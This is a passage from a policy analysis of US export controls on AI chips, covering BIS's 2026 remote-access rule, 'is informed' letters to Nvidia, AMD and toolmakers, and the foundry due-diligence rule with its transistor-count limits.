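BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In 2009, BIS advised that selling computing power was not subject to the EAR, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS confirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale says BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS's support for it suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

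The best answer to the objection based on the 2009 advice is that section 744.24 mostly regulates hardware. Shipping chips to Malaysia is an export in the ordinary sense, and BIS has long required licenses for exports because of what the recipient will do with them. The 2009 advice does not prevent this. The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed, but the EAR defines an in-country transfer to include a change of end use or end user, so BIS can claim that a new tenant is such a change.

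The rule's legal basis is weakest for the 90-day deadline, because a data center that keeps the same chips and Chinese customer hasn't exported or changed anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the required license would lift. BIS may be using the threat of future restrictions to get around this, since it can refuse an operator new chips even if it can't forbid the existing service.

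The rule also has an unusual origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it. Such disagreement doesn't make the rule invalid, but officials who doubt a rule may enforce it less eagerly.

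A court challenge would be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. Companies can instead ask BIS to change the rule during the 60-day comment period, which ends on 18 January 2027. That day is a federal holiday, which is probably why several firms give the deadline as the 19th. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key subjects for comments.

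### Whether the 2023 rule already covered renting

BIS also says in the preamble that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS reads "for" to include "on behalf of", so in its view the control covers a shipment to someone else's data center if a D:5 company directly or indirectly bought the chips, or is the data center's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

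The 50 percent test and the 12 million TPP threshold catch different data centers. The following examples assume that one Chinese company rents H200s from a foreign operator:

| Chips in the data center | Chips the company rents | Its access in TPP | Over 12 million? | Over 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |

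BIS may treat the smallest of these customers most harshly. It reviews applications under the new control case by case, but most direct sales to D:5 companies still face a presumption of denial, Katten reports. If BIS applies that presumption to majority renters too, an operator would have a better chance of getting a license for 800 chips in a large data center than for 600 in a small one.

BIS's reading is reasonable in some cases. If a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 servers because a Shenzhen company has signed a five-year lease on all of them, it is natural to say the servers are for that company. The 2009 advice doesn't contradict this, since it concerned providing computing power as a service, not shipping hardware.

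But the words "for an entity" contain no percentage, so nobody could have worked out from them that 49 percent was lawful and 51 percent was not. BIS also passed up chances to explain its view. In its May 2025 guidance, it addressed this kind of renting but warned of a license requirement only where the model would serve military-intelligence or weapons purposes. Its May 2026 guidance was specifically about the "for an entity" requirement but didn't mention remote users. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data centers "contestable", though stronger criticism seems justified.

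The dispute matters because BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 control, as BIS now interprets it, to disclose the violation voluntarily. Disclosure usually reduces the penalty, but here the company would also be conceding BIS's interpretation, so Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. If the original shipments were illegal, General Prohibition 10 also bars a company that knows about them from repairing, financing or even continuing to use the chips without BIS's permission. BIS has now told the whole industry which shipments it considers illegal.

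## US "is informed" letters

A chip seller often can't tell whether what it knows about a customer means it needs a license. BIS can settle this by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company, usually with immediate effect. BIS used these letters to restrict the A100 and H100 in 2022 and the H20 in 2025, when no listed threshold covered them.

### How BIS imposes a requirement by letter

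The power most relevant to AI chips is in section 744.23 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Paragraph (a) contains knowledge triggers for several uses and users, including supercomputers in China and Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Paragraph (b) adds a notice trigger, which works in four steps:

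1. BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to one of the uses in paragraph (a), directly or through diversion.
2. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, tells the company that it needs a license for a specific export to a certain end user.
3. If the official gives this notice orally, BIS follows it with a signed letter within two working days.
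4. The company drops the sale or applies for a license.

The regulation doesn't define "unacceptable risk", so BIS could find such a risk on evidence well short of the "high probability" that counts as knowledge, for instance if the harm would be severe. A letter under paragraph (b) can also cover any item under US jurisdiction, while the supercomputer control in paragraph (a) applies only to chips and computers in certain entries of the Commerce Control List. A seller that has received no letter must still comply with paragraph (a).

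Part 744 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) has separate sections on nuclear weapons, rockets and drones, chemical and biological weapons, and other end uses. Many of these sections give BIS a similar power to issue notices. BIS has to connect each letter to one of these uses, which helps explain why it has cited military risk for some chips and use in supercomputers for others.

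IFP explains that BIS can also use a weaker "red flag" letter to tell a company to investigate a transaction. The letter doesn't stop the sale, but a company that ships without resolving the red flags will have trouble claiming ignorance later.

### How a letter differs from a rule

A letter binds only its recipient. If BIS writes to Nvidia and not to AMD, AMD can still sell an equivalent chip to the same customer, unless AMD has its own knowledge of a prohibited use. AMD may not know that the letter exists.

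Paragraph (b) also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notify everyone by amending the regulations. BIS did something similar in October 2022, when it informed the public that all American citizens and companies need a license for certain work that supports advanced chip production in China.

Unlike "is informed" letters, rules have a public comment period, though it usually opens only after the rule is released. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) opened comments on that year's chip rule a week after releasing the text and received 41.

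Section 744.23 doesn't require BIS to publish its letters, and it doesn't forbid recipients to disclose them. Most of the known letters became public because a publicly traded company had to tell investors about lost sales, or because somebody talked to a reporter. A private company may have no reason to announce a letter, so outsiders can't count how many BIS has sent. They usually can't track the license applications that follow either, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps most applications confidential.

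### How a letter ends, and who can review it

Paragraph (b) sets no expiry date for letters and requires no periodic review, whereas an EU member state has to review each refusal every three years. BIS can withdraw a letter by sending another one or replace it with a rule. It can also leave the letter in force and start granting licenses, so that exports can proceed but still require a license.

A recipient that objects can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. The general appeals procedure allows 45 days to file, and the company must comply in the meantime unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

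The courts offer little more recourse. Because the 2018 act rules out ordinary judicial review, a company would have to claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second claim to challenge its place on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing and stressed how hard such claims are to win. A chip company also has a practical reason not to sue, because it will need future licenses from BIS.

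### Letters that a rule soon replaced

BIS used "is informed" letters to restrict sales to Chinese chipmakers before it used them to restrict sales of AI chips. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, BIS told Applied Materials in a September 2020 letter that the company needed a license to sell certain items to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, so other suppliers needed licenses too.

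On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the A100 and H100 to China, Hong Kong and Russia. The requirement also covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in processing and link speed. The stated reason was the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed the restriction in a securities filing five days later and warned that it could lose $400 million of sales in China that quarter. AMD received a similar notice about its MI250 chip.

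The letters contained a performance threshold that only their recipients could read. A smaller company could have lawfully shipped a chip as fast as the A100 without knowing that the government considered it dangerous. This situation lasted eight weeks, until published thresholds that applied to everyone took effect on 21 October.

BIS used a letter more narrowly in 2023. The revised thresholds were due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply them to its data-center chips immediately. Nvidia had to stop selling the A800 and H800 in China 25 days early. A competitor without such a notice could have kept shipping comparable chips until 17 November.

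### Whether the law already restricted the H20

In April 2025, before the H20 restriction became public, IFP argued that the pending Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s probably violated the existing supercomputer control. It urged BIS to send Nvidia a letter and follow it with a rule.

IFP's argument had three steps:

- The H20 is within the scope of the control. It falls under entry 3A991, a low-level entry for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, which the H20 far exceeds. The entry alone doesn't require a license for China, but the supercomputer control applies to chips in it.
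- ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered the chips for China.
- The buyers would probably put at least some of them into supercomputers, because about 2,700 H20s exceed the limit of 200 petaflops at 32 bits. To stay below it, the three companies would have had to divide their order among at least 494 clusters.

IFP also estimated that 2,700 H20s, with standard racks and aisles, would occupy about 15,000 cubic feet, well within the definition's limit of 41,600.

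IFP based its figure of 2,700 on the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision. The chip is slower at ordinary 32-bit precision, which raises the figure to about 4,550. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" speed and doesn't mention TF32.

IFP's main point still holds after the change. The buyers would still have needed nearly 300 separate clusters, and 4,550 chips in the same layout would fit into about 25,000 cubic feet. Companies that want to train large models have little reason to split their hardware into so many clusters, except to avoid the control.

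The evidence about past violations is weaker. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s, and concluded that it had probably used more. With 4,550 chips, the same training would take roughly two to five months, which is not unusual. IFP acknowledges that Tencent's published instructions mentioning the H20 cover only fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model after its initial training.

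Paragraph (a) is also difficult to rely on because it applies to an export when the seller knows where that item is going. Nvidia could have been nearly certain that some of the 1.3 million chips would end up in a supercomputer without knowing which shipments they were in. A court might still have found that sufficient, given the size of the order. A letter avoids the problem because BIS only has to find an unacceptable risk.

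### The H20 restriction and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, other D:5 countries, and companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. According to a report that IFP cites, NPR reported the same day that the administration had backed off restricting the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The public learned of the license requirement on 15 April, when Nvidia disclosed the notice.

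Nvidia said in its filing that the reason was a risk that the chips would go into a supercomputer in China. IFP later wrote that the notice told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer control, which is a stronger claim. A finding of violation could have exposed Nvidia to penalties for the million or so H20s it had already sold, while a finding of risk restricts future sales.

The sums were far larger than in 2022. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it could no longer use, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the following quarter. AMD, which received a similar requirement for its MI308 chip, estimated its charges at up to $800 million.

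The H20 notice covers a whole class of chips and every customer in China, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph (b), which refers to "a specific export" to "a certain end-user". The notice looks like a rule addressed to one company. BIS could answer that any large Chinese buyer might build a supercomputer. Nvidia didn't take the question to court.

On 14 July, about three months after the restriction, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the control had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on magnets made from rare earths, metals whose export China had restricted. In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

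The license requirement and the published review policy remained. Under section 744.23, applications for China faced a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review if an unrestricted foreign product performed the same function. IFP had argued that no Chinese chip could replace the H20 in sufficient quantity. The government could have relied on a Huawei chip as the foreign equivalent, but it promised approval before publishing any such finding.

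Some officials defended the sales on security grounds, arguing that American chips would keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei. They may be right, but they could have made the same argument in April, and Bessent's explanation suggests that the bargain mattered more than any new assessment of the risk.

When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it published the performance limits and conditions, so Nvidia, its Chinese customers and AMD could all read the same terms. In July 2025, AMD and those customers had to rely on company announcements and television interviews.

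### The letters on chip-design software

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Section 744.23 already required a license for such software if the seller knew that a customer would use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. The letters extended the license requirement to Chinese customers generally, including those that design simple chips for cars or washing machines.

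China accounted for about 16 percent of Synopsys's annual revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. On 2 July, after the United States and China agreed on a trade framework, BIS withdrew the letters with immediate effect.

BIS treated ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics, similarly. In the same period, it told American exporters that shipments to China carried an unacceptable risk of military use, and it withdrew the licence requirement for ethane on 2 July too. Anyone defending the software letters on security grounds has to explain why the risks from design software and ethane became acceptable on the same day.

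### The letters of 2026

The letters that BIS sent in April 2026 fit the purpose of paragraph (b) much better. According to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), BIS told several suppliers to halt shipments of certain tools and materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA reportedly received letters, and suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

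Officials believed the plants might make China's most sophisticated chips. Reuters had reported in March that Hua Hong's contract manufacturing business was preparing to make 7-nanometer chips in Shanghai, with support from a company backed by Huawei. Yet the business's website described one of the plants, Fab 6, as using much older 28- and 22-nanometer technology. The website didn't mention the other plant, which was thought to be under construction.

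A toolmaker that checked the website could have concluded that Fab 6 needed no special treatment. The letters corrected that impression without requiring BIS to restrict every Chinese factory or publish its evidence. Their effect may be limited, however. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called them a welcome first step but said they must also cover shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. According to Newsmax, Hua Hong may also be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese suppliers.

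Another letter became public through an Nvidia official's passing comment. After BIS restated on 31 May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses for advanced chips, the official said nothing had changed for Nvidia because a letter had already clearly imposed the requirement. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) also quotes an industry source's estimate that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through the apparent loophole during the previous year.

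Both accounts can be true. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which build them into machines they sell to data centers. A letter that binds Nvidia doesn't automatically bind a server maker. If the subsidiaries got their chips this way, other companies sold Nvidia's chips to customers that Nvidia had to refuse because of the letter.

### How much time a letter saves

The following table compares four cases. The last column gives the public rule that covered the same sales, because a letter saves the most time when no such rule exists.

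| Case | Early public sign | Letter | Public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | On sale from 2020 | August 2022 | In force 8 weeks later |
| H800 | On sale from March 2023 | October 2023 | In force 25 days later |
| H20 | Described in November 2023 | April 2025 | Supercomputer control, if the seller knew |
| Hua Hong plants | Reported in March 2026 | April 2026 | Control on advanced chip factories, if the seller knew |

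In 2022 and 2023 BIS had nearly finished the rules when it sent the letters, so the letters brought the controls forward by only weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, while the chips were on sale and the government hadn't yet decided to restrict them. The H20 is the clearest example, because the notice reached Nvidia a week after the press reported the $16 billion of orders but 17 months after the chip's specifications had become public.

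Those last weeks can still be valuable, because buyers stockpile when they know a restriction is coming, as Huawei did with memory in 2024. A letter gives them no warning, whereas the November 2026 rule gives companies 30 days to complete shipments already on their way, according to WilmerHale.

### When a letter is the right tool

A letter makes most sense when officials know something about a particular buyer that sellers don't, and can't publish it. The Hua Hong case seems to fit. A letter also removes doubt about what the law requires of its recipient, who can't later claim not to have known. Kharon quotes a company called Coastal that told BIS it hadn't known that unlicensed sales of ordinary, unlisted goods to two SMIC subsidiaries were prohibited.

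The case for a product-wide letter is weaker and depends on whether a rule soon replaces it. The unequal treatment in 2022 was tolerable because a rule ended it within two months. No rule replaced the H20 letters. BIS could have adopted IFP's proposed threshold for chips with high-bandwidth memory, which would have covered new suppliers as well as Nvidia and AMD and forced officials to explain the danger in public. Instead, BIS left the restriction in letters, so the government could trade it away without amending any regulation.

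A published rule doesn't prevent such bargaining. The president approved H200 sales with a surcharge before BIS wrote the rule that allowed them. But a rule gives Congress, competitors and allies a text to compare with the later decision. After a secret letter and a private promise of licenses, they have to rely on the government's account of what the risk was and why it has passed.

### The notice power in the November 2026 rule

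The November rule gives BIS another notice power, in section 744.24. According to National Law Review, BIS may require a license by informing a company that specified items carry an unacceptable risk of use in the restricted kind of data center, or of diversion to one. BIS can inform companies individually or by amending the EAR. WilmerHale describes the power as covering exports to certain persons or destinations.

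Because BIS can send "is informed" letters, the numerical limit protects sellers less than it seems to. Suppose an operator in Japan, which is not one of the five countries where the rule requires a license regardless of use, rents 700 of its 5,000 H200s to a Chinese company. That is under the limit of 12 million TPP, so a seller that has checked this can normally ship the operator more chips for other customers without a license. But if BIS suspects that the Chinese company will soon rent another 100, which would put it over the limit, it can tell the seller to get a license first.

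BIS could also use the power to settle doubtful cases, such as two related customers that each stay under the limit. If it does so by letter, the seller that receives the letter will learn the answer, but other sellers may not. If it amends the regulations, the whole industry will learn the answer, including operators trying to stay just below the limit.

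## The foundry due-diligence rule

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent AI chips may still be able to design its own and have a foreign company make them. National Law Review lists this as one of three routes to computing power that the November 2026 rule is meant to close. A company that makes chips designed by others is called a foundry, or a front-end fabricator in US rules. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, and US rules apply to its advanced chips because it makes them with American technology.

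A foundry often doesn't know how powerful a chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to work out from the file. The foundry may also send its dies to an outside packaging and testing company (OSAT), which can join several dies in one package and add memory. So the foundry has to rely on what the customer says about the finished chip, and the customer may be a front for somebody else.

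In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a red flag. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the listed thresholds. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have them combined elsewhere.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

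In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported that government officials had told him the number of dies exceeded 2 million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, put it at nearly 3 million. If each die performs the 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second commonly reported for the 910B, 2 million of them have a combined TPP of about 10 billion. That is more than three times the combined TPP of the H20 order that the United States stopped in 2025, though Huawei would have lost some dies in packaging.

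The US government responded with an "is informed" letter to TSMC. On 11 November 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Chinese customers with AI and graphics chips made on processes of 7 nanometers or below, where smaller numbers name more advanced generations of manufacturing technology. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions.

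The letter bound only TSMC, and it didn't help TSMC recognize a Chinese customer that worked through a company in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced a general rule for foundries on 15 January, along with new Entity List entries for companies in China and Singapore.

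### A presumption and three ways to overcome it

The rule uses a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the law assumes unless a party proves otherwise in a permitted way. It applies when a foundry or an OSAT wants to ship an advanced logic chip, meaning one made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything newer, or with non-planar transistors. The company must presume that the chip falls under entry 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. As the rule stood in January 2025, the company then checked three routes, any one of which was enough:

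1. **The designer.** The presumption falls away if an approved or authorized company designed the chip. The foundry can then rely on the designer's own figures for TPP and performance density.
2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished chip is below a transistor limit.
3. **Packaging by an approved OSAT.** An OSAT on BIS's list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

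If none of the routes is available, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled data-center chip. This presumption binds only foundries and OSATs, so a shop that later sells a phone containing the chip does not have to apply it.

BIS began with 33 approved designers, most of them American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, along with Taiwan's MediaTek and Japan's Sony. To join, a designer applies to a committee of US agencies, which reviews its ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't join, because BIS expects it to come under pressure to give foundries false information.

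Authorized designers are companies that BIS hasn't vetted but is willing to trust for a time. Their headquarters must be in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which contain most US allies, and they can't have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS this information and reports which chips it has sold them and how many. The foundry also fills in a vetting form for each designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

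Designers were supposed to have to apply for approval to keep this status starting in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, an applicant remains authorized for 180 days from its application. A designer that applies on the last day would lose the status at the end of June 2027, even if the committee still hadn't decided.

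### The transistor limits

For the two packaging routes, the foundry or OSAT estimates the number of transistors with a formula:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter. The company adds up the dies in the package and compares the total with the limit for the year in which it completes the export:

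| Export completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The count must be below the limit. The missing figure for 2028 looks like a drafting mistake, because the rule, read literally, raises the limit for chips without HBM to 35 billion in 2027, lowers it to 30 billion in 2028 and then raises it to 40 billion.

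The scheduled increases are sensible because every fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips improve. MediaTek's top phone chip of 2024 reportedly had about 29 billion transistors, so phone chips were already close to the first limit. MediaTek doesn't need the packaging routes because it is an approved designer, but a smaller competitor might.

### A phone chip and an AI accelerator

In May 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometer process. That process makes it an advanced logic chip, so TSMC had to start by presuming that it was meant for a data center. Because Xiaomi is based in Beijing, it could be neither an approved nor an authorized designer.

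The chip could still qualify through its transistor count. Xiaomi reports 19 billion transistors on a die of 109 square millimeters. The formula gives a higher number because it assumes that the designer fills the whole die as densely as the process allows. At about 215 million transistors per square millimeter, a common estimate for this process, it gives around 23 billion. That was low enough under the January 2025 rule if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged the chip.

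Suppose an unknown company in Singapore orders a copy of the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and uses HBM. The company isn't an approved designer, and it can't be an authorized one because Singapore is in neither of the required country groups. The chip is far above the transistor limit, so the presumption stands whatever performance the customer claims.

If Nvidia orders the H100, TSMC can rely on Nvidia's figures because Nvidia is an approved designer. That status doesn't take a company's chips off the control list, so the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, is still controlled. But it does give the foundry access to a license exception for manufacturing, which lets it send such chips to private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries for further production.

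Sophgo's order would have failed too, even if TSMC hadn't discovered the connection to Huawei. Sophgo couldn't have used the designer route because it is a Chinese company, and TSMC couldn't have used either packaging route for bare dies going to a packager that BIS hadn't approved.

### Why BIS counts transistors

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted criteria that companies in the supply chain could check themselves. A foundry knows which process it is using and how large the die is, and the packager knows how many dies go into the package. A customer can lie about how fast its chip will run, but it can't easily mislead the foundry about the size of a die the foundry is making.

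More transistors allow a chip to do more arithmetic at once, so the count says something about performance. The relationship is loose, though, as Nvidia's published or widely reported figures show:

| Chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 billion | 4,992 | 92 |
| H100 | 80 billion | 15,832 | 198 |
| RTX 4090 | 76 billion | about 5,300 | 69 |
| H20 | 80 billion, if it uses the H100's die | 2,368 | 30 |

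The H100 and the H20 would have the same transistor count, although the H100 has nearly seven times the TPP. The test also covers large chips that have little to do with AI training. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors. An unlisted designer with a similar product could not avoid the presumption.

More worrying for BIS, the limit may be too high to catch small AI chips. A chip with 29 billion transistors that used them as efficiently as the H100 would have a TPP of about 5,700, above the 4,800 threshold, although BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip. It could also have HBM, because the lower limit allows it. Such a chip would still be on the control list and require a license for shipment to China, but the rule would no longer give the foundry a reason to presume so.

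A buyer can also stay under the transistor limit by splitting a design across several packages, since the packaging routes have no counterpart to the performance density threshold. The limit applies to the total number of transistors across all dies in a package, so a chip with 80 billion fails, but four separately packaged chips with 20 billion apiece pass.

### What the chip industry objected to

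The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the US industry's revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that nobody was likely to use them to train AI. This would have spared makers of many ordinary chips a lot of paperwork. But a chip with 10 billion transistors and the H100's performance per transistor would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a high performance density, and entry 3A090 starts at 1,600 for dense chips. The association also offered a safer version, which would not exempt chips with HBM or with connections for joining dies.

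The association's objection about prototypes is stronger. Designers often share a "multi-project wafer", on which a foundry makes a few hundred dies for each designer to test a design cheaply. The rule treats these dies like a commercial order. The association proposed exempting them, or at least allowing each customer 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run. A few hundred prototypes can't supply a large data center, but BIS would also need a yearly cap to stop customers from booking run after run. The association also wanted an exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging.

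Under the third route, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation about the "final packaged IC" before it ships the dies, but the OSAT hasn't packaged anything at that point and can only attest to a plan. The association wanted BIS to drop this requirement for shipments to approved OSATs. BIS could instead accept a statement about the planned package and require the OSAT to confirm the count afterwards.

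The remaining requests concerned definitions. Foundries add nonworking "dummy" transistors to keep a chip's surface even, and the association wanted BIS to leave them out of the count. Because the official formula uses area and density, BIS would have to allow a lower density to do this. The association also asked whether a subsidiary of an approved company is approved too. It wanted BIS to let an approved OSAT's plant in a D:5 country rely on its parent's attestation, which would have moved the packaging to the places where BIS was least willing to trust the result.

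### The changes of November 2026

The rule on remote access to chips also changed the foundry rule. According to National Law Review, foundries and OSATs can no longer use the two packaging routes if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of these places:

- Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil

Small and medium-sized designers now have only the designer route. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that they had mostly relied on the packaging routes because they weren't on BIS's list. The same article describes the workaround that BIS wanted to stop, in which a Chinese company sets up a front in Southeast Asia, divides its design to stay under the transistor limit, and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips.

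The result appears to be reversed for Xiaomi's phone chip. TSMC would need a license to ship it, as it would for an AI accelerator, because no attestation about the chip's 19 billion transistors counts. The rule's wording leaves some doubt. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a passage under which the presumption covers chips "meeting transistor-count criteria", but it also reports that, under the preamble, designers in the three D groups cannot overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorized.

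TSMC seems to have adopted the stricter reading. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers get US licenses. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are more than a decade old. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules where they apply.

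The effects may extend beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments, including chips for phones and self-driving cars, for designers from other countries while it checked their compliance. The presumption for 16- and 14-nanometer chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The November change was to how a foundry can overcome it. Neither outlet reported how many shipments TSMC held or for how long, so the holds could mean a short delay for paperwork or a lasting loss of business.

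### A license requirement tied to the designer

The November rule also amended section 744.23 to require a license, whatever the destination, for advanced chips under entry 3A090.a whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. The January 2025 presumption had depended on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a foundry could apparently presume that a Singaporean customer's chip was controlled and still ship it within Taiwan without a license. The new requirement closes that gap for designers with neither status.

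Holland & Knight point out that this immediately affects designers in countries outside Taiwan and Groups A:1 and A:5, most notably Israel. An Israeli company can't become an authorized designer, so it needs approval from the US committee. If a startup in Tel Aviv designs an AI accelerator with a TPP of 5,000 and sells it only to American customers, TSMC needs a license to send the dies even to a packager in Taiwan. A German startup with the same chip can become an authorized designer by agreeing to the reports, at least for now.

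An Israeli designer of ordinary chips may be better off than a Malaysian one, depending on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Israel. Israel is in Country Group D:4, which covers countries of concern over missiles, and National Law Review names that group without exceptions. However, the 2023 license requirement for AI chips exempted Israel because it is also in a more favorable group. BIS says the November change affects designers in places that need a license for these chips. If the exemption still applies, an Israeli designer of car chips can keep using the transistor limits; otherwise, it is in the same position as a Malaysian one.

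Singapore, Malaysia and the other three newly restricted countries are also outside the groups whose companies can be authorized. Unlike Chinese companies, their designers can apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in April that extending the deadline would add about 20 approved designers. That is a small number for an industry with many young companies, and the November rule has given more of them a reason to apply.

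### A number, a list and a reversed burden of proof

TPP is precise, but a foundry often can't measure it, and its customer has a reason to understate it. Under an ordinary knowledge trigger, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew, or had good reason to believe, that Sophgo's dies would exceed the listed threshold. The foundry rule's presumption shifts that burden to the foundry, which needs a license unless it can produce the permitted evidence. The foundry therefore gains nothing by avoiding questions.

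The data-center control in the November rule requires only "sufficient" information, whereas a foundry using the packaging routes knows exactly which facts it needs and who may attest to them. The transistor limit makes this certainty possible, though it is a poor measure of performance.

The lists are the least predictable part, because a designer can read the factors that the committee considers but can't calculate the outcome from them. The lists also depend on approved companies being honest, and the authorized route depends on this with much less vetting. A front company in Taiwan with a well-hidden Chinese owner could register as an authorized designer and understate its chip's performance. The foundry's reports might eventually expose it, but probably after the first shipments.

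Before November 2026, the numerical threshold limited how much the lists mattered. Xiaomi could never join the lists, but it could still have a phone chip made because anyone could check that the chip was small. For designers in the restricted countries, the rule now looks much more like a control based on nationality. A foundry can apply for a license, but under the stricter reading, no evidence about the chip itself can exempt the foundry from needing one. This makes it harder to split a large design into small chips, but it also means treating a phone processor as an AI accelerator.

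## What each kind of control catches and misses

The foundry rule is meant to catch customers who lie about a chip's design. Smugglers of finished chips mostly lie about who will use them. Neither a performance threshold nor a catch-all control is enough by itself to detect a lie.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

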